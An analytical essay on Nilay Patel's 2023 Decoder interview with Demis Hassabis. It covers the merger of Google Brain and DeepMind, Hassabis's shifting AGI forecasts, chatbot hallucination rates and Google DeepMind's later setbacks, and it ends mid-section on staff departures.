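# The Verge's 2023 Decoder interview with Demis Hassabis on Google DeepMind

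## The interview and the merger of Google's two AI labs

In *Inside Google's big AI shuffle* (2023), Nilay Patel interviews Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's main artificial intelligence laboratory. The Verge, the technology news site that Patel edits, released the conversation on 10 July 2023 as an episode of his podcast *Decoder*, which lasts about an hour, along with a lightly edited transcript. Google had formed the laboratory less than three months earlier by merging two older ones, DeepMind and Google Brain.

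Hassabis grew up in London as a chess prodigy and co-created the video game *Theme Park* at 17, according to a short biography in The Next Web. He took degrees in computer science and cognitive neuroscience and co-founded DeepMind in 2010. The interview began with the merger, which suited Patel, who jokes that *Decoder* is a show about org charts. The two men then discussed when AI might match human abilities, a leaked memo in which a Google engineer argued that the company had no lasting advantage over open-source rivals, the workers who label training data, and the false statements that chatbots present as fact. They also discussed regulation and a one-sentence warning about extinction from AI that Hassabis had signed.

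Engineers train a large language model on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on one. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error, guided by a score or reward. Hassabis's example was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by starting from random moves and playing tens of millions of games against itself. Scaling means improving a known kind of model by making it larger and giving it more data and computing power. Scaling is expensive, which was a large part of the reason for the merger.

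### Why Google had two labs

Patel first asked why the two groups had been separate. Hassabis said that he and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010, when deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of artificial neurons, was new and graphics chips were becoming fast enough to run it. The founders bet that a focused team could make quick progress by combining deep learning with reinforcement learning and some ideas from neuroscience. They tested their systems on games because games produce plenty of data and have clear winners. By 2014 they could see that they would need far more computing power, and Google had the most computers in the world.

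Google bought DeepMind for $600m in January 2014, after Hassabis had spent much of 2013 negotiating terms under which it would operate as a separate entity, according to the magazine feature *DeepMind and Google*. He told Patel that the agreement also covered the research agenda. DeepMind would pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, and would use AI to speed up science. This research produced its best-known results, AlphaGo, which beat the world champion at Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. When Google reorganised under a holding company, Alphabet, DeepMind became Google's sister company, while Google Brain stayed inside Google under the engineer Jeff Dean. Google Brain did much of Google's work on language models and was, as Hassabis put it, "a bit closer to product".

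Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, had given Patel a compatible explanation two months earlier, in Decoder's *Google’s Sundar Pichai talks Search, AI, and dancing with Microsoft* (2023). He said he had been content to let two teams explore because they had different strengths. He said DeepMind's people believed in reinforcement learning early "in a way Google wasn't".

The division was never clean, because DeepMind had an applied team that worked with Google's product groups. Hassabis credited the team with hundreds of launches, most of them invisible to users. He also said DeepMind's systems had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by nearly 30 percent. He cited this record to argue that his job had hardly changed. Alphabet expects its other side ventures to become independent businesses, but nobody had ever asked DeepMind to do so.

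This rather harmonious history leaves out DeepMind's reported attempt to win more independence from Google. In May 2021, The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* summarized a report by Parmy Olson of The Wall Street Journal that Google had ended years of negotiations by refusing. The founders had apparently suggested the legal structure of a nonprofit, reasoning that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. Google answered that it had invested too much money for that to make sense. (DeepMind's losses had reached £477 million in 2019.) A review board made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's future work. DeepMind did not deny the talks, and its spokesperson said that the company had "explored different structures" and still enjoyed "operational autonomy".

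In the July 2023 interview, Patel did not ask about DeepMind's earlier request for more distance from Google, and Hassabis did not bring it up. By then Hassabis was claiming "some latitude" over processes and systems, which sounds like much less than autonomy. *Google's big AI push will combine Brain and DeepMind into one team*, published by The Verge in April, had already connected the request to the merger, which put the people who had made it inside Google.

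### What ChatGPT had to do with it

Google announced the merger on 20 April 2023. In a note to staff published that day (Google DeepMind, 2023), Hassabis said that the new lab needed to work faster and simplify its decision-making, and that it would bring the talent together with the necessary computing power. In a parallel note published by Google, Pichai described "one focused team" backed by the company's computational resources, and neither man mentioned ChatGPT.

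Patel thought Google had merged its labs entirely because of ChatGPT, or at least that it looked that way from outside. In his account, researchers and a few journalists had been talking about language models for years. Then OpenAI released one that anybody could use, people "freaked out", Microsoft built the technology into its search engine Bing, and Google responded with the merger. He asked Hassabis whether it had felt that way inside Google.

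Hassabis accepted that the merger followed ChatGPT's release, but said the link was "more indirect". He argued that ChatGPT had revealed nothing new about the technology, since Google, OpenAI and the start-up Anthropic already had large language models with roughly the same capabilities. The strength of public demand surprised everyone, he said, including OpenAI. He took it as confirmation of what researchers had sensed for two or three years, that AI was mature enough to move from the laboratory into products. In his view, AI had therefore entered "more of an engineering phase", which demands huge amounts of computing power and engineering effort, and even Google had to choose which projects to back. Having two labs with overlapping projects was a poor way to do that, so Google merged them.

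Hassabis's claim that the capabilities were "roughly the same" is the hardest part of his argument to check. Google certainly had a conversational model before ChatGPT. In the May 2023 interview on Decoder, Patel recalled a public demonstration in which Pichai had chatted with the planet Pluto. Pichai explained that he had in effect been talking to LaMDA, a Google model that the company had restricted to the role of Pluto for safety. But when Google opened early access to its chatbot Bard in March 2023, The Verge found that it often did worse than its competitors. This doesn't refute Hassabis, since a weak product can have a strong model behind it, but it does make his claim harder to demonstrate.

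He was right about the public's appetite. Phillips (2026), in *DeepMind CEO Called It Wartime When ChatGPT Hit 100 Million Users*, reports that guesses inside OpenAI about how many people would use ChatGPT ranged from a few thousand to tens of thousands, and that the company prepared servers for 100,000. A million people signed up within five days. Patel suggested that the industry missed this appetite because earlier showpieces such as AlphaFold did things no ordinary person could imagine doing, whereas a chatbot writes the email you would have written yourself, perhaps at a C-plus standard. Hassabis agreed but insisted that AlphaFold had so far done the world more unequivocal good.

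The point about computing power has held up best, partly because people have explained it the same way for years. Pichai said in May 2023 that a shortage of computing resources was holding the teams back, and that they had begun working together on Gemini, Google's next family of large models, before the merger. Almost three years later, Hassabis gave Fortune the same reason, saying that even Google "didn't have enough compute" for two frontier projects (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*).

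The premises are mostly sound, but they don't make ChatGPT any less important. If every lab had similar models and the only news was the public's reaction, then the reaction to ChatGPT is what changed. Google had deliberately kept two labs for nine years while the cost of training models rose, and its decision to merge them in April 2023 still needs an explanation. The joint work on Gemini doesn't settle the matter either, because Hassabis's note to staff dated the labs' coordination to "recent months", which could easily all fall after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

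Phillips quotes Hassabis telling the author Sebastian Mallaby at the end of April 2023, "This is wartime", and adding that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". Phillips's investment column gives the quotation second-hand. If it is accurate, Hassabis used the language of war within days of the merger, but some ten weeks later, speaking to a journalist with a large audience, he talked about indirect consequences.

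Pichai has since given an account close to Patel's. In May 2026 he returned to *Decoder* for The Verge's *How Sundar Pichai is rethinking Google for the AI era* (2026), and Patel replayed part of his answer that August in The Verge's *Does Google even want to win at AI?*. Pichai said people "were adopting these technologies faster than we had expected", and he realised that Google had to organise itself for that. He didn't name ChatGPT in the passage, but he very likely meant it. Computing costs would probably have forced the labs to merge eventually, and ChatGPT probably determined when they did.

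Hassabis also objected to Patel's description of Pichai walking in and announcing the decision. He described a long conversation among the leaders of several groups about what products were now possible and what resources they would take. Pichai gave a similar account in 2023, saying that Dean had wanted for some time to be a chief scientist and spend more time on engineering, which left Hassabis as the natural leader. Patel was still not persuaded in 2026, when he said that Pichai "had to pick a winner". The accounts are partly compatible, since Dean may have wanted the scientist's job even though the merger left only one lab to run.

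### Whether the labs fitted together

In the spoken introduction to the episode, Patel said Hassabis had to manage "a culture clash between two very different organizations". In April, The Next Web had reported an internal rivalry. When Patel asked about the reports, Hassabis replied that the culture was "a lot more similar" than outsiders had suggested, and that the merger had been "surprisingly smooth and pleasant".

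Earlier in the same conversation, explaining why the labs had been separate, he had said that "the cultures were quite different". The two statements can be reconciled, since the earlier one compared DeepMind with Google's internal AI teams in general and didn't distinguish culture from remit, and two groups of researchers can have different jobs and still think alike. But as evidence of similarity he mostly cited the labs' achievements. While planning the merger, he said, the leaders had listed the top ten breakthroughs from each lab, and the combined list covered 80 to 90 percent of the past decade's advances underlying modern AI. That shows that both labs were very good, but very good labs are often bitter rivals. His more relevant points were that the researchers knew and respected each other and had collaborated on individual projects for a decade.

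Hassabis was calling the merger smooth a couple of months into the job, before the difficult part was over. When Patel asked about the lab's structure, he said it was "still evolving", because he did not want to break anything that worked. He also kept referring to "both teams", until Patel asked whether he was running two teams or trying to make one. "No, no, for sure it's one unified team," Hassabis said, calling it a "super unit". He then added that they were still forming the new culture and that by the end of the summer "we'll be a single unified entity". The only concrete sign of progress he gave was Gemini, which, according to Pichai, the labs had started together before the merger.

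Pichai later described the merger less cheerfully. In May 2026 he told Patel that creating one AI team out of Brain and DeepMind was "harder than it sounds", and compared it to being told to combine Stanford and MIT into a single department or university. In 2023, a few weeks after the announcement, he had said that "just a few conversations led to the right outcome", but he was talking about the choice of leaders, which is easier to settle than how a couple of thousand researchers work together.

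The comparison is consistent with part of what Hassabis said. Stanford and MIT are much alike: both are elite, technical and full of people who could work at either. Anyone trying to merge them would still face loyalties, duplicated departments and two sets of professors who each expected to be in charge, and similar cultures would not help much with that. Hassabis may well have been right that the labs resembled each other, but "smooth" looks premature. Pichai had his own reasons to stress the difficulty in 2026, since a hard merger reflects better on the executive who ordered it, and he added, "I think we're doing that well". But he was still using the present tense nearly three years after the summer in which Hassabis had expected to finish.

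By 2026 Hassabis was again speaking of two cultures. Fortune (2026) quotes him on "trying to combine the best of both cultures". In April, on the podcast 20VC, he described a merger of Brain's computing resources with DeepMind's research culture, according to The Next Web's summary in *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026). People from Brain might have described it differently. Dean, who had led Brain, left Google that August to start a company, in the same week that Hassabis moved from chief executive to chair, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

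## When Hassabis expected human-level AI

DeepMind's 2014 agreement with Google called for it to pursue AGI, and Patel asked when it would achieve this. The answer depends heavily on the definition. Hassabis's definition covers every human cognitive capability, whereas OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

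A system could meet the economic definition and fail Hassabis's. It might write software, keep accounts, draft contracts and deal with customers better than people do, and so outperform them at most paid work, but still fail the "Einstein Test". Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis has proposed this test, which would train a system of the same design only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Very few jobs involve developing new theories of physics, so failing the test would hardly affect how the system did on the economic measure.

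Hassabis gave his fullest definition of AGI at Davos in January 2026, in the Kantrowitz interview *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*. He said he meant "all" the capabilities, including inventing a new theory of physics or, like Picasso or Mozart, a new genre of art, as well as the physical skill of an elite athlete. Kantrowitz objected that many people would call such a system superintelligent. Hassabis replied that individual humans have done all these things, whereas a superintelligence would do what no human brain can, such as think in 14 dimensions. His reply holds for each ability separately, but no one person has had them all, so his definition demands much more than the phrase "human-level" suggests.

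### What he predicted in 2023

Asked how many years away AGI was, Hassabis said he "would not be surprised if we approached something like AGI or AGI-like", and he gave the period as "in the next decade". Patel promised to check back in ten years, but the prediction may be hard to judge because Hassabis said "approached", not "reached", and "something like AGI" is vaguer than AGI. Saying he would not be surprised is also weaker than saying he expected it. Hassabis committed himself only to the view that something close to AGI by July 2033 was not very unlikely.

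Hassabis's remark that he wouldn't be surprised by AGI within the decade doesn't give a probability. It would fit a 20 percent chance or an 80 percent chance. Moments later he said that the field might "hit a brick wall with current techniques and scaling", and that this wouldn't surprise him either. Both could happen, since a new idea might get researchers past the wall before 2033.

Hassabis reasoned that the date depended on how many breakthroughs AGI still needed, since breakthroughs are harder and take longer than scaling. Nobody knew that number. Performance might keep rising as labs added computing power, or the returns might diminish until only a new idea could help. He concluded that nobody could predict the timing with any certainty, though one could watch the trends. He thought a lab should push both scaling and exploratory research "as hard as possible" and judge by the results.

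Hassabis's premises support the conclusion that human-level AI could come soon or not, but they don't establish a figure of ten years, which presumably came from his sense of the trends. His advice to pursue both larger models and new kinds of model is sensible for a lab with enough resources. But chips training a larger model can't test a new kind at the same time, and Hassabis had told Patel earlier that even Google had to choose which projects to pursue.

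By January 2026 Hassabis was less neutral about whether scaling would be enough to reach AGI. He told Kantrowitz that AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs", and that if pushed he would side with those who doubt that scaling is enough. But he was sure that large foundation models, the broadly trained models behind today's chatbots, would be a key component of AGI. He disagreed on this with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who, according to Hassabis, considers them a dead end. He also said that existing methods still had plenty of room to improve, so they had not hit the brick wall.

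The distinction between scaling and innovation has become harder to apply. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that what he calls scaling up "also involves innovation", and the most important advance since the 2023 interview combined the two.

### Tool use and the next wave

Patel, who thinks of computers as modular, asked whether a language model might serve as the front end while something like AlphaFold did the specialised work. Hassabis said researchers were pursuing this idea in a field called tool use. When a person asks the language model to fold a protein or play chess, the model recognises a specialised job, passes it to another program and reports the result in words or pictures. Hassabis compared the central model to a "switch statement", the programming construct that sends each case to its own piece of code. The user might see only one big system. He thought the next generation of AI would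 probably work this way, and he said tool use was on the "critical path" to AGI.

Hassabis also said that chatbots lacked planning, reasoning and memory. He expected planning and deep reinforcement learning to come back in the next wave, and thought there would be "entirely new types of products" within a year or two.

Hassabis's prediction about reasoning was right. In September 2024, fourteen months after the interview, OpenAI released o1, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Other labs, including Google DeepMind, followed with similar models. The prediction favoured reinforcement learning, which was DeepMind's speciality, but it was specific and came true on schedule. It also shows why his two categories, breakthroughs and scaling, are hard to separate. The labs found a new way to train language models, which looks like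 a breakthrough, and then improved it by adding computing power, which is scaling.

Agents, meaning AI systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps, took three years to become useful, rather than one or two. In a talk at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, Hassabis said that 2026 was the year when agents and tool use had become "genuinely useful in people's workflows".

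AI systems have been improving quickly. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, follow the evaluation organisation METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete, counted in the time the task would take a person. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that two of them had cut their estimates of how long this task length takes to double, from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. If the length doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. The forecasters say the measure has flaws, and it covers software, where progress has been unusually fast.

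Memory has lagged behind. Kantrowitz complained that the models have a "goldfish brain", because they can look something up with a tool but the underlying model doesn't change. Hassabis agreed that nobody had solved continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends. Google had just released a feature that draws on a user's personal data, and he called it "baby steps". The lack of continual learning is a serious gap by his own standard, since he told Kantrowitz that learning is "synonymous with intelligence".

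### Five years for five years

Before asking Hassabis about dates, Patel recalled asking car executives, early in the show's run, when self-driving cars would arrive. They all said five years, and had been giving that answer for five years. If a forecaster always gives the same number of years, the predicted date moves a year later every year, and the forecast is worthless. Patel added that for AGI the number seemed to have got smaller lately.

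Self-driving cars are a better comparison for AGI than Hassabis made them sound. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, was by then already carrying paying passengers around Phoenix in driverless cars, but the expected date for a car that could drive itself anywhere kept moving back. AGI could go the same way, with systems that do most things very well while people argue for years about the rest.

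We can check whether Hassabis has been repeating himself like the car executives by turning each of his forecasts into a date. In May 2023, two months before he spoke to Patel, he said that human-level AI could be "just a few years" away (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*). His July answer was more cautious. In 2025 he gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by the end of the decade. When the moderator of a World Economic Forum panel reminded him of this in January 2026, he said he was still on "the same kind of timeline". Later in the session he spoke of five to ten years, a range that begins at about the end of the decade.

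His estimates then got shorter. In April 2026 he thought AGI very likely within five years, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report on his forecasts for the year. It also quotes him as saying "three to five years" at Stanford. That phrase isn't in McDowell's transcript, where he gives about the same estimate, 2030 plus or minus a year (transcribed as "20, 30"). In July he wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away" in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay mostly about testing frontier models. In October he told The Wall Street Journal two to three years. Kanchwala quotes him as saying, "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

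| Date of forecast | What Hassabis said | Implied arrival | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | Would not be surprised by something like AGI "in the next decade" | By July 2033 | Patel |
| 2025 | 50 percent chance by the end of the decade | Even odds by about 2030 | World Economic Forum |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 | Kantrowitz |
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By April 2031 | 澎湃新闻 |
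| June 2026 (publication of the Stanford talk) | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 | McDowell |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Kanchwala |

Between July 2023 and October 2026, the far end of Hassabis's range moved from 2033 to 2029, so Patel's objection doesn't fit him. If he had behaved like the car executives, he would still have been saying "in the next decade" in October 2026 and pointing to 2036. But his estimates didn't move steadily earlier. The range he gave in January 2026 ran to 2036, later than anything he had told Patel. And his October 2026 window was almost the same as the one he had given in January 2025, when he said AGI was "probably three to five years away", or early 2028 to early 2030.

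Nobody can check Hassabis's forecasts yet, because none of the periods they cover has ended. A forecaster who keeps revising in the same direction has repeatedly been wrong in the same direction, which is a poor reason to trust the newest forecast. A more charitable explanation is that events surprised Hassabis, who said at Stanford that several things he had thought "a bit further out" had already arrived. But a general rise in excitement would produce the same revisions. Kanchwala notes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has also spoken of two to three years, but that the two men define the goal differently and their agreement on a number doesn't prove it right.

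One of the reasons offered for the October forecast is weak. 澎湃新闻 connects it to progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company that Hassabis also runs, which raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 and planned to apply for its first human trial by the end of the year. Progress in drug design is poor evidence that human-level AI is close. AlphaFold was very good at predicting protein structures without being a general intelligence, and a better successor wouldn't be one either.

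Google was having setbacks too. Hassabis had given up the chief executive's job two months before the October forecast, in a restructuring that followed model delays and a string of high-profile departures (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). His optimism is therefore hard to explain as simply a report on his own lab's schedule.

### The missing pieces

A sceptic can base most of the case against Hassabis's October forecast on his own remarks in January. He told Kantrowitz that AI still lacked continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of the context window (the material a model can take into account at once) and long-term planning. He said that current systems were "nowhere near" the highest human creativity and that robotics was "way off". At the World Economic Forum he added that forming a new hypothesis is much harder than solving an existing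 problem. In October he expected AI to have all of these abilities within two to three years.

These are research problems, some of them decades old, and by his definition AGI requires solving all of them. Suppose four remain, and each has a 70 percent chance of being solved within three years. If they are independent, the chance of solving all four in that time is about 24 percent. Hassabis had told Patel that research is "never a straight line", so it is odd to predict that several research problems will all be solved so soon.

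The best reply is that the problems are related. A model that kept learning from experience would almost by definition have a better memory, and it would probably plan better too. This may be why Hassabis speaks of only one or two breakthroughs even though his list of missing abilities is much longer. The list can also shrink quickly. Reasoning was on it in July 2023, and a little over a year later OpenAI was selling a reasoning model.

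This makes two to three years possible, at least for abilities that exist purely in software. It helps much less with physical skill, because engineers have to build robots and test them in real time. Hassabis conceded at Davos that "hardware in the loop" may limit how fast AI can improve itself. His October window is therefore easier to believe for a system that meets the economic definition in OpenAI's contract than for one that meets his own.

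The AI Futures Project expects its milestones, which differ from Hassabis's, even sooner. In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development considerably. By then, roughly, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Such a system could still lack physical skill and artistic originality. Their other milestone, which is closer to Hassabis's AGI, is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. They give it a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

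Their main evidence is an estimate by METR that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, and that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration is due to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of that happening by November was under 4 percent. The estimate is uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At the bottom of that range, AI's own contribution falls to a factor of about 1.2. But several simpler extrapolations, including one from the share of Anthropic's research that AI already automates, also give dates between late 2027 and mid-2028.

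The disagreement with Hassabis is largely about what happens once AI can do AI research. He told the Davos panel that it was not clear AI could keep improving itself without a human in the loop, and that in some fields doing so might itself require AGI. A computer can check code and mathematics quickly, whereas a chemist may have to make a compound and test it. He was still doubtful when he spoke to Semafor in June. According to AI科技大本营's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (2026), a Chinese account of that conversation, he didn't much believe that models improving themselves through text and code alone would lead to AGI, because intelligence has to understand the physical world. If the superhuman researchers do arrive in 2027, they will have roughly two to three years to find whatever is missing before the end of the period he predicted. If they don't, human researchers will have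 to find most of it themselves, and late 2029 looks early.

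## Research and product pressure inside one lab

Hassabis thought that building products would help Google DeepMind find what AGI still lacked. Patel saw "a real tension" there, because the merged lab belonged to a company under pressure to win customers. Hassabis's reasons for optimism were these:

- People will want a universal assistant that they use many times a day to plan trips, choose books and get through their work. It needs planning, memory and reasoning.
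- AGI needs the same abilities.
- Millions of users give researchers feedback that internal tests can't.

He concluded that product work and research would help each other, in "a really neat feedback loop".

He illustrated the value of outside feedback with AlphaZero. DeepMind could see that each version beat the last, but it had to test the program against a human champion or a conventional chess program to find out whether its internal measurements were meaningful. For a chatbot, the public provides that outside test. The launch of ChatGPT is good evidence for his view, since the labs had tested language models for years without discovering how much people wanted them.

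A product may satisfy users with a simpler version of an ability that AGI needs, which weakens the claim that the two need the same abilities. An assistant can "remember" a customer by looking up stored notes, but AGI in Hassabis's sense needs a model that keeps learning. That is much harder to build, so a lab under commercial pressure has good reason to release the note-based version and postpone work on continual learning. Users also can't ask for advances they can't imagine. There was no mass consumer demand for protein structures, yet Hassabis considers AlphaFold the most beneficial thing AI had done. Products help research when both need the same thing next, but he gave no reason to expect that this would usually be the case.

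Hassabis was also inconsistent about resources. He promised to bet "maximally" on both scaling and new ideas, but he also said that even Google had "got to pick our bets carefully". Google could perhaps fund both generously, but somebody would still have to decide how much each gets, and research without customers is easy to cut.

By 2026 the lab was also competing for chips with Google's customers. *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that Google was selling Anthropic more than 20 percent of the AI chips it would ship between mid-2026 and the end of 2027. (GCP is Google's cloud business.) Google would be unlikely to sell so many chips to one of the lab's main rivals if it were backing the lab "maximally".

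### The "no moat" memo

Patel raised a leaked memo that claimed Google had no moat, meaning an advantage that competitors couldn't easily copy. Its author argued that open-source models running on people's laptops would improve faster than a closed company's. Hassabis said, "I think that memo was real", but he wouldn't take it too seriously. He hadn't read it in detail but disagreed with its conclusions. He mentioned the danger of giving bad actors access to powerful systems, which is a reason to worry about open models but doesn't show that they will lose to closed ones.

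Hassabis mainly pointed to Google's record. He said that the two labs had produced many of the past decade's breakthroughs, that he had "the biggest collection of great researchers in the world", and that he saw no reason why they should stop. Patel asked whether Google's moat was that it had invented most of this technology and so would invent most of what came next. Hassabis replied that he didn't really think in terms of moats, but that he was an "incredibly competitive person".

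Google could keep inventing things and still lose, because other companies can use its inventions. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it. The prediction also depends on the inventors staying, since a lab's record is largely the work of people who can leave. In a single week in June 2026, Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer who was helping to lead Gemini, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic.

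The memo was half right. By August 2026, Kan and colleagues ranked Gemini eighth or ninth and judged Google's newest model generally worse than the best Chinese open-source models. But the leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, sell closed models. When Patel asked about moats, Hassabis left out Google's more durable advantages, including its own chips, its cloud business and products with billions of users.

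### How accurate a product must be

Patel had looked up his friend John Gruber, a technology blogger, in the experimental AI version of Google's search engine. The answer credited Gruber with pioneering the use of the Mac in newspapers and inventing WebKit, the software at the core of Apple's Safari browser. Patel asked whether such a product had to reach a certain level of truthfulness before Google released it to everyone.

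Hassabis said that conventional search was the "gold standard" and that every company's generative systems were "a long, long, long way away" from it. He didn't say how close they had to get before release, and he described the standard as something to work towards, which left Google free to launch before reaching it. In May 2024 Google released AI-generated search answers to all its American users as AI Overviews, and within days people were sharing one that recommended putting glue on pizza.

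Hassabis said he believed the AI search results but sometimes double-checked them, especially in science. When he asked chatbots for the key papers in a field, they listed plausible titles of papers that didn't exist and attributed them to the field's most famous researchers. He expected systems to address such errors by using search to check their facts or by reviewing their own drafts, the way a chess program examines a move before playing it.

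He was less direct about "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and another colleague. "Stochastic Parrots" argued that a language model strings words together by probability without reference to meaning, and warned about biased training data and environmental costs. The paper caused a bitter dispute at Google, and Gebru and Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team, left. Patel asked Hassabis whether he had read it and whether he had concluded that language models would lie to people and that Google would be responsible. Hassabis agreed that the models hallucinate, or present false statements as fact, and said that Google was working on it. He didn't say whether he had read the paper, whether its argument was right or who would be responsible.

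DeepMind built the chatbot Sparrow to see how factual and how obedient to rules a language model could be. Hassabis said the lab could make a model perhaps ten times better on these measures, but sometimes at the expense of its fluency and creativity, which made it less useful. He called this a Pareto frontier, where improving one quality means giving up some of another. Still, he saw no theoretical reason why these systems couldn't reach "extremely high levels of accuracy and reliability in the next few years".

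*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from the AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis, gives a way to check this three years later. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined or got partly right. The rate shows how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the answer, not the share of all its answers that are false.

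Out of 100 questions, Gemini 4 Carbon would answer 58 correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining 42 that it answers wrongly, is 11 percent, so it would give about 5 wrong answers and decline or partly answer the other 37. Its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, would answer 48 correctly and has a hallucination rate of 4 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a rate of 59 percent in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which ranks it second for accuracy but gives no accuracy figure. The table therefore assumes 67 correct answers for Astra, just above the 66 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

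| Model | Hallucination rate | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (accuracy assumed) | 59% | 67 | 19 | 14 |

When Argon gives a full answer, it is right about 96 percent of the time, compared with roughly 78 percent for Astra. But Astra gets 19 more questions right, and Argon leaves about half of the questions without a full answer. Sparrow's trade-off was much the same, except that its accuracy came with duller answers rather than fewer full ones.

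Google has been improving the trade-off between avoiding wrong answers and giving correct ones, though. On an earlier version of the test, Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88 percent. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, cut that by 38 points, according to *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* from The Decoder, a news site unrelated to Patel's podcast. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) then reported a rate of 15 percent for Argon. Between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Argon, wrong answers per 100 questions fell from about 22 to about 8, while correct ones fell only from 55 to 50.

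So Hassabis was largely right about what was technically possible. The questions are also hard and test recall, so a model that can search the web should do better in everyday use. But he was talking about the whole field, and OpenAI's models moved in the opposite direction, from 50 percent for GPT-6 Astra to 59 percent for its successor. The commercial incentives are mixed, because customers also want answers. Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models gives accuracy twice the weight of not guessing. Google soon replaced Argon in the Gemini app with the newer Gemini 4 Neon, as Constantin reported in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026).

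### Gemini's rise and the neglect of coding

In October 2024 Google moved the team behind the Gemini app into Google DeepMind, so the same lab now built the models and ran the app. This went well for a while. Gemini 3 took the lead in November 2025, and OpenAI declared a "code red", as Google had done after ChatGPT. Gemini 3.1 Pro led Artificial Analysis's index again in early 2026. By August the app had more than 950 million monthly users.

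But by then Google's models had fallen well behind. Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Google had unveiled Gemini 3.5 Pro in May, promised it for June, and missed both that date and another in mid-July. Google said the model was still in testing, while Kan and colleagues said Google had quietly cancelled it. Argon, which appeared at the end of September, was Google's first large model in more than seven months.

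Three engineers at the lab blamed the delays on its failure to prioritize coding. One of them told Nolan that in the summer of 2025 Google had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while rivals pulled ahead on coding and agents. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, believed that Google had scrapped and rebuilt the base of Gemini 3.5 Pro after the model did poorly at coding.

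The weakness had not been apparent from rankings. The Decoder reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for agent-based coding in early 2026, but it later scored only about 4 percent on a harder set of command-line tasks, compared with 57 percent for Argon.

This counts against Hassabis's argument, because the lab already had ample user feedback. An app's makers can learn from its users how to improve the chat, but they learn little about programmers who use a competitor's product.

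Anthropic fits the argument better because its coding tool, Claude Code, made its models useful to programmers, and a model that writes good code can also help build the next one. On The Verge's podcast in August 2026, Patel called the commitment to this kind of self-improvement "a religious belief" inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Products can evidently drive research when a lab picks the right one, but Google spent a crucial year on the wrong product.

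### Departures and defence work

One engineer told Nolan they had worked 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time" during the race to catch up. Employees attributed the departures to lavish offers from competitors, frustration at being behind, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public.

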